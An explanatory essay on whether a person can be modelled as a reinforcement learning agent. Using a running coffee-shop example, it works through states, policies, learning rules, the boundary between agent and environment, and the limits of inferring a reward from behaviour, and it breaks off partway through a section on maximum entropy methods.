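# Can a human being be modelled as a reinforcement learning agent, and where would that agent begin and end?

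## What does it mean to call something a reinforcement learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn, by trial and error, to act so as to gain as much reward as possible. Research on how animals learn inspired many of its core algorithms, and psychologists and neuroscientists have since used them to model animals and people. The field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), includes people among its first chapter's examples of agents, which include a chess master choosing a move, a newborn gazelle struggling to its feet and a man, Phil, making his breakfast. Whether a person is a reinforcement learning agent depends on what the description requires and how strong a claim someone is making by applying it.

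### The loop of observation, action and reward

The description divides the world into an agent, which is whatever selects the actions, and an environment, which is everything else. At each step the agent receives an observation and a reward, which is a single number, and selects an action that may affect the next observation and reward. Psychologists speak instead of an organism that receives stimuli and sends responses, and control engineers of a controller that sends control signals to a "plant". *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker* (Sutton, 2022) argues that these different terms mean essentially the same thing. The steps need not be fixed lengths of time, and actions can be of any size. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the textbook's chapter on the formal problem, gives examples ranging from setting the voltage on a robot's motor to deciding whether to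 go to graduate school.

Suppose Ruth buys a coffee every morning on her way to work. Her action is her choice of café, and her observations are whatever she sees, hears and tastes along the way. We can stipulate that her reward is 1 for a good cup and 0 for a bad one, but it is much harder to say what a real person's reward would be.

The simplest formal version of the loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP, in which the agent observes the state directly. A state is a summary of the past sufficient to predict what follows each action. The environment is a function p(s′, r | s, a), which gives the probability that state s′ and reward r come next, given the present state s and action a. The formula leaves out everything earlier because, once s is known, the earlier history doesn't change the prediction. This is the Markov property. It is a requirement on the state rather than an assumption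 about the world, so the state has to include anything in the past that still matters. Suppose Ruth's café gives every tenth coffee free. "Standing at the counter" is then not a full state, since what happens when she orders depends on how many coffees she has already bought. The state also has to include the number of stamps on her card.

A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's goal is to maximise its return, the total of all the rewards to come, and Sutton and Barto call the idea that every goal comes down to such a total the reward hypothesis. If the interaction has no natural end, the total may be infinite, so the usual definition shrinks later rewards by a discount rate γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

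G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a good cup at the next step is worth 1, a good cup one step later is worth 0.9, and a good cup ten steps after the next is worth about 0.35. An endless run of good cups is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. With γ = 0, only the next cup counts.

The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there onwards if it follows its policy. The value of an action in a state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action first and follows its policy afterwards. A state's value can differ from its reward. The street corner where Ruth turns off towards a good café gives her no coffee, and so no reward, but it has a high value because it leads to the café.

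Ruth does not observe everything that matters, however. Suppose that one of two baristas works in the back room all week, out of her sight. One makes a good cup nine times in ten, the other three times in ten. Ruth's problem is now a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the state is hidden and the agent receives only observations that depend on it. The agent can still construct a proper state by using its history, the whole sequence of observations and actions so far, to calculate how probable each hidden state is. These probabilities are called a belief state. If Ruth starts the week thinking the two baristas equally likely, one good cup raises the probability of the better barista to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75, by Bayes' rule. This calculation requires her to know how good each barista is, and agents seldom know their environment that well. They may have to use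 an agent state instead, a rougher summary that they update at each step and that may omit things that matter.

The most general version does not use states. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines an agent as a function from histories to probabilities over actions. It defines an environment as a function from a history and an action to probabilities over observations. There must be at least two possible actions and at least one possible observation. Reward does not appear in these definitions, but Sutton and Barto, in their version with histories, treat it as a known function of the observation. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) uses much the same formulation, calls the function from histories to action probabilities a policy, and does not require the observations to reveal the state.

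### Learning values, and planning without them

A function from histories to actions can have learning in it, since its output may shift as the history grows, but the definition leaves open how the learning works. The simplest rule keeps an estimate V of the reward that an option brings and corrects it after each try:

V becomes V + α(r − V)

The term in brackets is the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward obtained and the reward expected. The step size α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error goes into the correction. Psychologists often call this the delta rule. Suppose that Ruth tries a new café, expects nothing of it, and gets three good cups in a row, with α = 0.5:

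| Visit | V before | Reward | Prediction error | V after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

The errors shrink as the estimate approaches 1, and a cup exactly as good as Ruth expected would leave her estimate unchanged. A bad cup on the fourth visit would produce an error of −0.875 and lower the estimate to about 0.44. With this step size, the latest cup always makes up half of the estimate, the cup before it a quarter, and so on. This weighting suits a café whose quality drifts. If the quality never changed, a step size of 1/n on the nth visit would do better, because the estimate would then be the plain average of all the cups so far.

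So far, the rule covers only the immediate reward. To learn about later rewards, the agent replaces r with r + γV(next), the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the state it has reached. The corner near Ruth's café starts with a value of 0 and brings no reward. When she walks from there to the café, whose value is now 0.875, the error at the corner is 0 + 0.9 × 0.875 − 0, or about 0.79, and half of that is added to the corner's value. If she repeated the walk, the streets earlier on her route would gain value too, starting with those nearest the corner.

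An agent that chooses by consulting such stored values is model-free. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* presents this strategy as an elaboration of Thorndike's Law of Effect, the principle that actions which led to reward become more likely. A model-based agent instead learns how its environment works, including where each action leads and what reward is available there, and plans by working through the possibilities before it acts. Pearce, Fuchs and Keller (2022) give an example in *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks*, a review of research on eating. They suggest that stopping at the same coffee shop every day on the way to work is probably model-free, while finding the shop closed and going home to make coffee requires a model.

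The two kinds of agent differ most when something changes. Suppose a friend tells Ruth that the machine at her usual café has broken. If she plans with a model, she can go elsewhere that morning. The news doesn't affect her choice if she relies only on stored values, because V changes only when she drinks a cup of coffee. With her usual café at 0.875 and a rival at 0.4, she would have to drink two bad cups before the rival had the higher value.

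Experimenters have used this difference to tell habits from goal-directed behaviour. In a 1981 study by Adams and Dickinson, which Sutton and Barto describe, rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then took the lever away, gave the rats free pellets and injected some of them with a poison that causes nausea, until those rats would no longer eat the pellets. When the lever came back, now disconnected from the dispenser, the injected rats pressed it less than the others from the start. Pressing had never been followed by sickness, so they seem to have combined the fact that the lever brings pellets with the fact that pellets are bad. Not every psychologist accepts that explanation. A year later Adams compared rats that had made 100 rewarded presses with rats that had made 500. The poison sharply reduced pressing in the first group and had little effect in the second,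 as one would expect if long practice had turned pressing into a habit. Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed in 2005 that animals run both processes and act on whichever is more reliable at the time. Planning tends to control behaviour early, when the animal has little experience, and stored values tend to control it later.

### Three things the claim can mean

"Reinforcement learning" names a problem, a family of methods for solving it, and the field that studies both. Sutton and Barto blame many confusions on a failure to distinguish the problem from the methods. The confusion is worse between disciplines because, as *What do reinforcement learning models measure?* points out, machine learning, cognitive science and neuroscience use the term differently. Someone who calls a human being a reinforcement learning agent may be making any of three claims.

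On the format reading, calling a person a reinforcement learning agent means that the person can be described as an agent exchanging signals with an environment. This is a weak claim. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) stresses that the functions for agent and environment "are not restricted in any way". The format is so easy to fit that a thermostat qualifies, with the temperature as its observation and "heat on" and "heat off" as its actions. It is still useful for recording what passes between an agent and its environment.

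On the as-if reading, the person behaves as though they were maximising some reward. This claim can be false, at least if the person making it names the reward beforehand. Someone who chooses the reward afterwards can say that Ruth wanted to do exactly what she did. The as-if reading also leaves open how the behaviour came about. Evolution, for instance, can produce skilled behaviour in an animal that learns nothing in its lifetime.

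Under the mechanism reading, something in the person learns by reinforcement learning computations, such as using prediction errors to correct stored values. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* distinguishes the agent function, an abstract mapping from what the agent has perceived to what it does, from the agent program that implements it. Very different programs can implement the same function.

Ruth's coffee shows that one reading can hold when another fails. Suppose she alternates between two cafés on her route, however good the coffee is. The format reading holds, because her policy gives probability 1 to the café she did not visit yesterday. Suppose also that one café serves a good cup on eight days in ten and the other on four in ten. If good coffee is the reward, the as-if reading fails, because alternating brings her an average of 0.6 good cups a day and going only to the better café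 would bring her 0.8.

Now suppose that she goes to the better café every day because a colleague who had tried both told her to. She behaves exactly as a maximiser of good coffee would, but no prediction error contributed to her choice, so the mechanism reading fails to explain it.

Something like this may happen on a larger scale. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model*, reanalysed seven datasets in which people learned from feedback which key went with which picture. Two processes together best explained their choices: a short-lived memory for what had worked, and a habit that grew stronger each time a person made a choice, right or wrong. Neither is reinforcement learning in the standard sense. But in simulations, memory led to the better option often enough for choosing it to become a habit, and the habit came to resemble a policy learned from reward. Collins does not rule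 out that reinforcement learning also contributes. In a large set of human data, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) also found reasons to doubt models that, like the delta rule, only adjust a single reward prediction up or down.

The mechanism can also be present in someone who is far from maximising anything. If Ruth learns by the delta rule and always picks the café with the higher estimated value, one unlucky cup on her first visit to the better café may keep her away for good. Sutton and Barto ran a purely greedy learner of this kind on 2,000 random problems with ten options each, and it found the best option in only about a third of them. Evidence for one reading therefore cannot simply stand in for evidence for another.

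All three readings need a boundary between agent and environment. The format reading requires deciding which signals are actions and which are observations before writing down the two functions, and the mathematics does not determine that choice. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) notes that swapping the two sets of signals turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. Formally, the café could be the agent, with Ruth's orders as its observations and its coffee as its actions.

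The as-if reading requires a reward that reaches the agent from outside. If Ruth's reward is her pleasure in the coffee, then whatever produces the pleasure belongs to her environment, even though it is inside her head, because Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as outside it. On the mechanism reading, the learner may be much smaller than a person. Sutton and Barto allow an agent to be one component of a larger system, such as one that monitors a robot's battery and sends commands to the robot's control system. The rest of the robot is part of that agent's environment. If a circuit in Ruth's brain learns from prediction errors, most of Ruth may also be part of that circuit's environment.

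## What would count as the states, actions and policy of a person?

Suppose Ruth has lost her keys and is standing in the hall, looking at a coat, a table and an open door. The hall looks the same whether or not she has already searched the coat's pockets, but she is less likely to find the keys there if she has. What she sees is therefore an observation and not a state, because it leaves out part of the past that affects what will follow from her next action. To model Ruth as an agent, we have to add her memory to what she sees.

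### Memory and the agent state

Her whole history would be enough, since it leaves nothing out. But it grows with every step, and nobody carries all of it around. What she can keep instead is an agent state, a running summary that she updates from the summary she had a moment ago, the last thing she did and what she now observes. If u is the function that does the updating, then

s(t) = u(s(t−1), a(t−1), o(t))

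Suppose Ruth's summary consists of the probabilities that the keys are in the coat (0.5), the kitchen (0.3) and the car (0.2). She searches the coat, where she would find the keys four times in five if they were there, and finds nothing. The chance that the keys were in the coat and she missed them is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, while the chances for the kitchen and the car are still 0.3 and 0.2. These add up to 0.6, so she divides each by 0.6 and gets 0.17 for the coat, 0.5 for the kitchen and 0.33 for the car. She needs to know her last action to do this, because finding nothing lowers the probability only of the place she searched. She doesn't need to remember earlier searches, because the probabilities already reflect their results. States can be entirely mental, and *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives as one example not being sure where an object is.

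Most people looking for their keys probably keep something cruder, such as a list of the places they have tried, and the list may have gaps. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats an agent state as a way of sorting all possible histories into a finite number of classes. The agent's policy then treats every history in a class alike. If Ruth remembers only the last place she looked, her agent state falls short of a full state. It puts "kitchen, coat" and "car, coat" in the same class, so she may search the kitchen again needlessly.

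Sutton builds his common model of the decision maker around this summary, which he calls the subjective state. The model has four components. Perception, the function u, turns the stream of observations and actions into the subjective state. The other three are a reactive policy, which maps that state to an action; a value function; and a transition model, which predicts where each action leads and so makes planning possible. When Ruth pictures herself walking to the car in the rain and decides to check the kitchen first, she is using something like the transition model and the value function.

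Sutton uses "perception" broadly, to include a chess player seeing threats and pawn structure on a board. He avoids calling the transition model a "world model" because so much of what an agent knows about its world is already in how it represents states. Perception and the reactive policy must both be fast because together they set the agent's reaction time.

Sutton's four-component model assumes more about a person than describing them as a function from histories to actions, which requires neither a value function nor a transition model. Sutton included only components that many disciplines already recognise. He left out curiosity and exploration, and he thinks a single agent rarely has all four components fully developed. He supports the model with parallels between disciplines, such as Edward Tolman's experiments with rats that seemed to use a map of their maze. These parallels are better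 evidence that the disciplines have converged than that people are built this way.

Ruth can also make up for what she cannot see by changing her surroundings. If she tips her bag out onto the table, one look will tell her whether the keys were in it. Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, think the field has neglected this kind of behaviour. Their examples include expert Tetris players, who rotate falling pieces on the screen although they could do it in their heads, and people who keep notes. They argue that reward maximisation does not explain such behaviour well, because tidying a desk, for example, brings no reward at the time and the standard learning rules treat its later benefits as noise. They propose a separate drive towards "coherence", a good fit between an agent and its surroundings, though they have only sketched the mathematics. Their argument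 is about why people arrange their surroundings. It doesn't rule out modelling Ruth as an agent, and they accept that the complete history of observations always satisfies the Markov property.

### How people divide up possibilities

Ruth herself divided the places the keys might be into "in the coat", "in the kitchen" and "in the car". She could have separated the left pocket from the right, or asked only whether the keys were indoors. The rules of a board game more or less define its states, but in most of life people have to define them for themselves. Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that how they do this is part of what they value.

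Aronowitz's main example is Masha, who grew up keeping Jewish religious law and later became an atheist. Masha no longer thinks it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy. But when she plans a meal, she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy, which can lead her to a different meal than if she had asked whether she wanted something spicy. Aronowitz thinks Masha's old values survive in her state space, the set of states and options among which she chooses. They would be gone if a person's values were just whatever her reward system currently rewards.

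By comparison, the designer of an artificial agent in a hedge maze first decides what to reward, then picks the most useful way to divide the maze into states. This is the division whose plans yield the most reward after subtracting a penalty for the computation they require. An agent that trims the hedges has to distinguish their heights, while one that only has to get out needs only a floor plan. An observer could guess each agent's goal from its state space, but the state space merely reflects the goal, because the designer chose the states to suit it.

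Aronowitz argues that human state spaces do not form in this way. People tend to see a new event as beginning when the scene moves from indoors to outdoors, or when something surprises them, whatever they currently want. Language also affects where people divide events. When Gerwien and von Stutterheim asked people watching videos to press a key whenever a new event began, French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it when a moving figure changed direction, which is also where French tends to introduce a new verb. Memory is also slow to update, so a division that once served a person's values may outlast those values. Human state spaces would then contain information about values that current rewards do not, and this information would have its own causes. Aronowitz concludes that state spaces are part of the basis of valuing. On this view, Masha is ambivalent, and she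 could become consistent either by planning her meals differently or by taking up some of her old concerns again.

The evidence does not fully support the conclusion. A key press at a change of direction reveals something about the viewer's language but very little about what she cares about. Aronowitz also says she cannot identify any study that has looked for past values in present state spaces. And someone could accept all the facts about Masha and still call her question about meat or dairy a leftover habit. Aronowitz replies that her view gives us better grounds for criticising people. Her example is Hamza, who always picks the option that is best for birds. When he buys windows, he compares single with double glazing and never considers the coating, although he knows it matters more to birds. If he keeps doing this, she would say he is ambivalent about birds. It seems just as natural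 to say he cares about them but does not think things through.

A weaker conclusion still makes it hard to model Ruth as a reinforcement learning agent. Her surroundings alone don't determine her states, and we can hardly choose them without some idea of what she wants. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) offers a formal framework in which an agent's description of the world and its view of what is desirable both emerge from its goal, whereas standard reinforcement learning treats the two as separate.

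### Actions and the length of a step

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1998) describe a traveller who decides whether to visit a distant city, then whether to fly or drive, then whether to take a taxi, and so on down to the muscle contractions that lift the telephone to her ear. Steps at any of these levels could count as actions, and so could a decision to go to graduate school, because reinforcement learning allows actions of any size.

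However, the agent takes one action per step, and these actions last for very different lengths of time. A semi-Markov decision process can handle this by letting an action take any number of ticks of an underlying clock. If an action takes k ticks, the agent multiplies the value of the state it reaches by γ to the power k. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) criticise the existing theory for treating each of these long actions as indivisible, and aim to describe long actions in terms of the smaller ones inside them. This suits people better, because someone who has decided to fly can still change her mind on the way to the airport.

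The format does not fix the length of a step, but that length affects the other numbers. Suppose Ruth discounts later rewards at γ = 0.9 with steps of a year. With steps of a day, the same preferences require a γ of about 0.9997. If we kept γ at 0.9, a reward a year away would be worth about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ of the same reward now, and graduate school could never be worthwhile. A person's discount rate is therefore meaningless without a stated step length. On the mechanism reading, there may be a correct length to discover, because whatever does the learning in Ruth's brain needs some minimum time to take in an observation and respond. On the format reading, whoever is describing her chooses the length.

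Mental acts are harder to classify. According to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, some actions might control what an agent thinks about or where it focuses its attention. Suppose Ruth stops searching for her keys and tries to remember when she last had them. If we call this an action, the memory that comes back is an observation, and the part of her brain that supplied it belongs to her environment. We can instead make remembering part of the updating function u, in which case nothing has crossed the boundary between agent and environment, and Ruth has not acted. Either way, she remembers driving home and goes to look in the car, but the two descriptions differ over what she could learn. If remembering is an action, her policy controls it, and she could come to do it more often because it tends to lead to reward. If it is part of u, changing her policy will not change how often she does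 it.

A person considers only some of the actions open to her. Aronowitz points out that someone can know what jai alai is (a ball game) and never ask herself whether to play it. If Ruth's action set contains everything she could do, nearly all of it will never occur to her. If it contains only what occurs to her, it changes from moment to moment. An MDP allows this, because the available actions can depend on the state, but Ruth's state must then include what has occurred to her.

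### Learning and following a fixed rule

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* treats an agent as a policy whose output can depend on its whole history. This differs from the usual view, in which a learner has a policy for a while and then improves it. Under the paper's definition, everything Ruth learns in her life would belong to a single fixed policy, whose output changes as her history grows.

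Suppose she chooses between two cafés, A and B, by the rule "repeat if rewarded, otherwise switch":

| Day | Café | Cup | Ruth as a learner | Ruth as a fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | good | keeps the policy "always A" | after A and good, choose A |
| 2 | A | bad | changes to "always B" | after A and bad, choose B |
| 3 | B | good | keeps "always B" | after B and good, choose B |
| 4 | B | bad | changes to "always A" | after B and bad, choose A |

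Ruth can be described as a learner with two very simple policies and a learning rule that picks one of them after each cup. She can also be described as following a single fixed policy that takes the last café and the last cup as its input. Both descriptions give the same choice after every possible history, so nobody could tell which was right by watching her.

The paper proves that for any agent in any environment, there are infinitely many sets of policies that do not include the agent itself and among which it behaves as if it were switching. Such a set is called a basis, and whether an agent ever stops learning depends on which basis we choose. If both cafés sometimes serve a bad cup, Ruth will never settle on "always A" or "always B", so relative to those two policies she goes on learning for ever. But we could instead choose a basis of "always A" and "start at B, and after that repeat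 if rewarded, otherwise switch". Ruth starts at A, so she agrees with "always A" on the first morning and with the other policy on every morning after that. Relative to this basis, she learned once, after her first cup, and then stopped.

The paper gives two reasons for thinking that this does not make the definition empty. The first is a conjecture that any definition of continual learning will depend on some arbitrary reference point, an idea that some of the same researchers have since extended to agency itself. The second is that the choice of basis is far from arbitrary in practice. Someone who builds a neural network decides which of its numbers training can change, and the possible settings of those numbers form the basis. This is a good reply for networks, but nobody designed Ruth. To find the right basis for her, we would have to discover what in her brain changes with experience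 and what stays the same, which is a question about mechanism that we cannot answer using the format.

More recent work restores the distinction. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* and in *Position* (2026), which argues that systems should go on learning after deployment, a policy maps agent states to actions, and a separate learning rule maps histories to policies. Whether Ruth counts as learning then depends on what her agent state contains. If it contains only the last café she visited, no single policy can reproduce her choices, because after a visit to A she sometimes stays and sometimes leaves. She must be changing policies, and so learning. If her agent state also contains the last cup, one policy covers all her choices.

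Whether a learning rule keeps adjusting or settles down can still make a large difference to an agent's reward. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* describes an experiment in which agents moved around a grid whose walls and rewards switched among ten arrangements, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a switch at each step. One agent corrected its estimates with a constant step size of 0.1, while the other's step size shrank towards zero. The agent with the constant step size earned more on average. Both agents are fixed functions from histories to actions, but the first responds more to recent history.

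This freedom reflects a gap in the field that Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) call the environment spotlight in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers have a standard mathematical model of an environment, the MDP, but no comparable model of an agent. Q-learning, a popular algorithm that stores a value for each action in each state, is only one way an agent might work, whereas the MDP covers a whole family of problems. Abel and colleagues echo Sutton's call for a common model of the agent and note that several recent proposals agree on many points. But anyone who calls Ruth a reinforcement learning agent is relying on a theory that describes her surroundings in much more detail than it describes her.

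### Causes that bypass the senses

Ruth's policy is supposed to depend only on her history, but her coffee is a counterexample. Suppose the café sometimes runs out of ordinary beans and uses decaffeinated ones that taste exactly the same. On those mornings her observations and reward are the same as usual, but she behaves differently at ten o'clock because there is no caffeine in her blood. If she notices that she is sleepy, that is an observation, but caffeine also affects how quickly and carefully she acts when she has noticed nothing.

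Injury is a more drastic case. A blow to the head that wipes out Ruth's memory of the morning changes her agent state without the normal update by u. Sleep is easier to fit into the model. If each step is a decision, Ruth goes to bed at one step and gets up at the next with a somewhat different policy, and feeling rested explains only part of the change. We could instead let the steps continue through the night, with "lie still" as her action, and treat the changes as part of u. This works because her own brain produces most of them, whereas caffeine and blows to the head come from outside.

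The assumption they violate is often called Cartesian, after René Descartes, who divided the mind from the material world. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates it with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. The game is therefore a function from button presses to pictures, and nothing in it can directly alter his brain. Emmy acts in the real world and is part of what she is trying to change. She has no well-defined channels for input and output. She is smaller than her environment, so she cannot hold a complete model of it. She can reason about and improve herself, and she is made of the same kind of stuff as everything around her. *Embedded Agency* calls agents like Alexei dualistic and argues that our best theories of rational action are nearly all about them.

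A human being is plainly an embedded agent like Emmy. Caffeine and injury can affect her because she has no clean channels separating her from the world, but being part of the world also makes it harder to say what choosing is. The format's environment function has to give a result for every action, including those the agent will never take. Suppose an agent is certain that it will take a five-dollar bill and leave a ten-dollar one. Taking the ten then has a probability of zero, so the agent has to divide by zero to work out the result of taking it using ordinary conditional probability. This is a serious difficulty for a theory of how Emmy should reason, but less so for someone who is only describing her, since scientists ask what would have happened otherwise about everything they study.

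Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) prove in *The World Is Bigger!* that, under certain conditions, an agent inside its environment can still fit the format. They treat the environment as one large computation and the agent as a small part of it. Their example environment is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells. A cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. To predict its colour two steps ahead, we need the 24 cells around it, and we need more cells for each further step.

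Lewandowski and colleagues define an agent as a set of cells that hold its internal state, with other cells for its input and output. One function updates the internal state from the input, and another produces the output. The agent's boundary over a given number of steps is everything outside the internal state that can affect it within those steps. They prove that if the boundary for some number of steps is exactly the input, the agent faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) and acts on it by a policy with memory. The reinforcement learning format therefore fits if nothing can affect the agent's internal state except through its input.

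Ruth does not meet this condition if her input is only what she sees, hears, tastes and feels. She does meet it if we enlarge the input to include the chemistry of her blood, her temperature and any force acting on her brain. The mathematics allows this, since it does not require an agent to be aware of its observations. But an anaesthetic would then be an observation after which Ruth's policy is to lie still, and a stroke would be one that changes most of her later choices. Neither is close to what people normally mean by an observation. The condition also does not distinguish agents from other things, because every finite patch of the Game of Life has a boundary of this kind, whatever the patch contains.

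### What the format rules out

If we have only a record of what happened, the format rules out almost nothing. The probability of any sequence of actions and observations is equal to a product:

P(a₀, o₁, a₁, o₂, …) = P(a₀) × P(o₁ | a₀) × P(a₁ | a₀, o₁) × P(o₂ | a₀, o₁, a₁) × …

The chain rule lets us write the joint probability of any two alternating series of events as a product of factors, each giving the probability of one event given all the events before it. If we call one series actions and the other observations, the factors for the actions make up a policy and the factors for the observations make up an environment. By this definition, Leeds would have a policy if we called its noon temperature the action and its evening ice-cream sales the observation.

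The caffeine case can be modelled this way too, but the resulting policy describes the café as well as Ruth. Suppose that on her first morning in a new job, Ruth speaks up in a meeting with probability 0.8 if her coffee contained caffeine and 0.4 if it did not. The café serves the two kinds equally often, and she cannot tell them apart. Given everything she has observed, she speaks up with probability 0.6, and by the chain rule that is her policy. If the café then stops using decaffeinated beans, the probability rises to 0.8, even though Ruth is the same person and has observed nothing new.

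The format reading makes a real claim about Ruth if it means that her policy belongs to her, and that we could put her in different surroundings and find the same function from histories to actions. This claim is false when the world can change her without going through her senses. It is roughly true over short periods in which nobody drugs her or hits her on the head, which covers most of the situations psychologists study.

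A person's policy is also limited because the person is part of the world. The general definition allows a policy to be any function of the history, including one that depends on the taste of every coffee Ruth has ever drunk. But Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent inside its environment has finite capacity and cannot produce some patterns of behaviour. A person's agent state must therefore be limited in size, though this still allows an enormous range of possible people.

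Claims that name a particular agent state are much easier to refute. The rule "repeat if rewarded, otherwise switch" implies that Ruth's next choice depends only on the last café and the last cup. If she returns to café A when its first bad cup follows ten good ones, but switches when it follows only one, the rule is wrong and her state has to include more of her past.

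## Does a person's behaviour show what reward they are maximising?

To test the as-if reading on Ruth, we need to know which reward she is supposed to be maximising, and the obvious way to find out is to watch what she does. If she walks past one café every morning to reach another five minutes further on, she presumably values something about the further café more than five minutes of her time. Inverse reinforcement learning is a systematic way to make this kind of guess. It starts with a policy and looks for the reward that the policy maximises, which is the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning.

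### Inferring a reward from choices

Economists have worked on much the same problem since the 1970s. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In each, a researcher proposes a reward, calculates what someone maximising it would do, compares this with people's actual choices, and adjusts the reward until they match as closely as possible. The largest application they know of used 110 million trips on Google Maps to estimate how travellers weigh things like traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

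A reward can be useful in this way without being the travellers' own. Both fields assume that people choose rationally, but even then many rewards can explain the same choices. Ng and Russell call this problem "degeneracy" in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which describes the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. That set always includes a reward of zero for everything. If nothing Ruth does earns her any reward, no policy can beat the one she has, so she is maximising her reward whatever she does. Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out the all-zero reward, but they offer it as a heuristic, and nothing guarantees that a person's real reward has this property.

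### Three explanations of a slice of cake

Suppose Ruth says she wants to be healthy, but eats a slice of cake every night. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide any explanation of behaviour into a reward and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into a policy. The planner contains all of a person's rationality, biases and weakness of will. In Ruth's own account, the reward is for health and the planner gives in to cake. At least three other accounts predict exactly the same behaviour:

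| Explanation | Reward for cake | Reward for no cake | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximiser | 1 | 0 | takes whichever reward is higher |
| Perfect minimiser | −1 | 0 | takes whichever reward is lower |
| Indifferent chooser | 0 | 0 | eats cake, whatever the rewards |

If Ruth is the maximiser, she loves cake and gets what she wants every night. If she is the minimiser, she hates cake and always chooses what she hates. If she is the indifferent chooser, she doesn't care either way and acts out of habit. A friend who wants to help her should bring more cake in the first case, throw it away in the second and needn't do either in the third.

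We can extend all three accounts to the rest of Ruth's life. The maximiser gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever Ruth would do in each situation and 0 for anything else. The minimiser gets the same rewards with the signs reversed. The indifferent chooser has a habit that covers every situation. Further observation can't rule these accounts out, and Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows a person's complete policy. They also prove that any reward is compatible with any policy, so Ruth's cake is compatible even with a reward for winning elections. Their one-line proof is that there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the policy anyway.

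If we can choose the reward after seeing how a person behaves, we can describe anyone as acting as if they were maximising a reward, even if their choices are partly random. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that, under a standard model of noisy choice, any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is optimal for some reward, but that this reward may not be the person's own.

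Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several theories fit the same data, doesn't help here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any reward and planner that together yield Ruth's policy can be turned into a program for that policy by adding the short instruction "apply the planner to the reward", so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. The three accounts in the table are all close to this minimum, because each needs little more than that program. The maximiser, for example, needs only two extra instructions, "give 1 to whatever the policy does" and "pick the highest".

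Simplicity also fails to distinguish Ruth's own account from its opposite. Suppose we put a minus sign in front of her reward, so that she wants to be unhealthy, and change the planner so that it reverses the sign of any reward before acting on it. The two changes cancel out, so her behaviour stays the same, and the program is barely longer.

These results depend on the programming language, because someone could invent a language in which Ruth's own account is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by assuming that a reasonable language can express a few basic operations briefly, which seems fair. They also conjecture that any account we would find sensible is much longer than the three in the table, since it has to specify exactly how Ruth goes wrong. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would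 pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include details like these. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this conjecture but don't prove it. Even if it is false, we can't use simplicity to tell whether Ruth wants to be healthy or unhealthy.

### What further assumptions can settle

People do infer each other's goals from behaviour, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as roughly rational, and that these do not come from observation alone. The methods that recover a reward from behaviour all rely on such assumptions.

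One method is to change Ruth's options. Suppose we know that the least she would accept to skip the cake is between nothing and £8, and we offer her £4. If she accepts, we offer £2 the next night, and if she refuses, £6. Each offer halves the range, so ten offers are enough to find her price to within a penny. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) prove a general version of this in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An observer who can choose the tasks can find a person's reward to any desired accuracy, up to an added constant that doesn't affect behaviour, whereas watching the person in a single task never identifies it. The number of tasks needed grows only logarithmically with the accuracy required.

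They assume that the person acts optimally in every task, brings the same underlying reward to all of them, and adds the observer's payments to it. If Ruth skips the cake for £4, we learn that she doesn't eat it in all circumstances. But she could still be an indifferent chooser with a more complicated habit, such as eating cake unless someone offers her more than £3. She could also be a minimiser who hates cake and hates £4 even more. The method excludes the minimiser by assuming that Ruth wants the money. Few people would dispute that assumption, but it is about her reward, which is what we were trying to discover.

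Maximum entropy methods allow for people who do not always make the same choice. They assume that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

P(a) is proportional to exp(Q(a)/λ)

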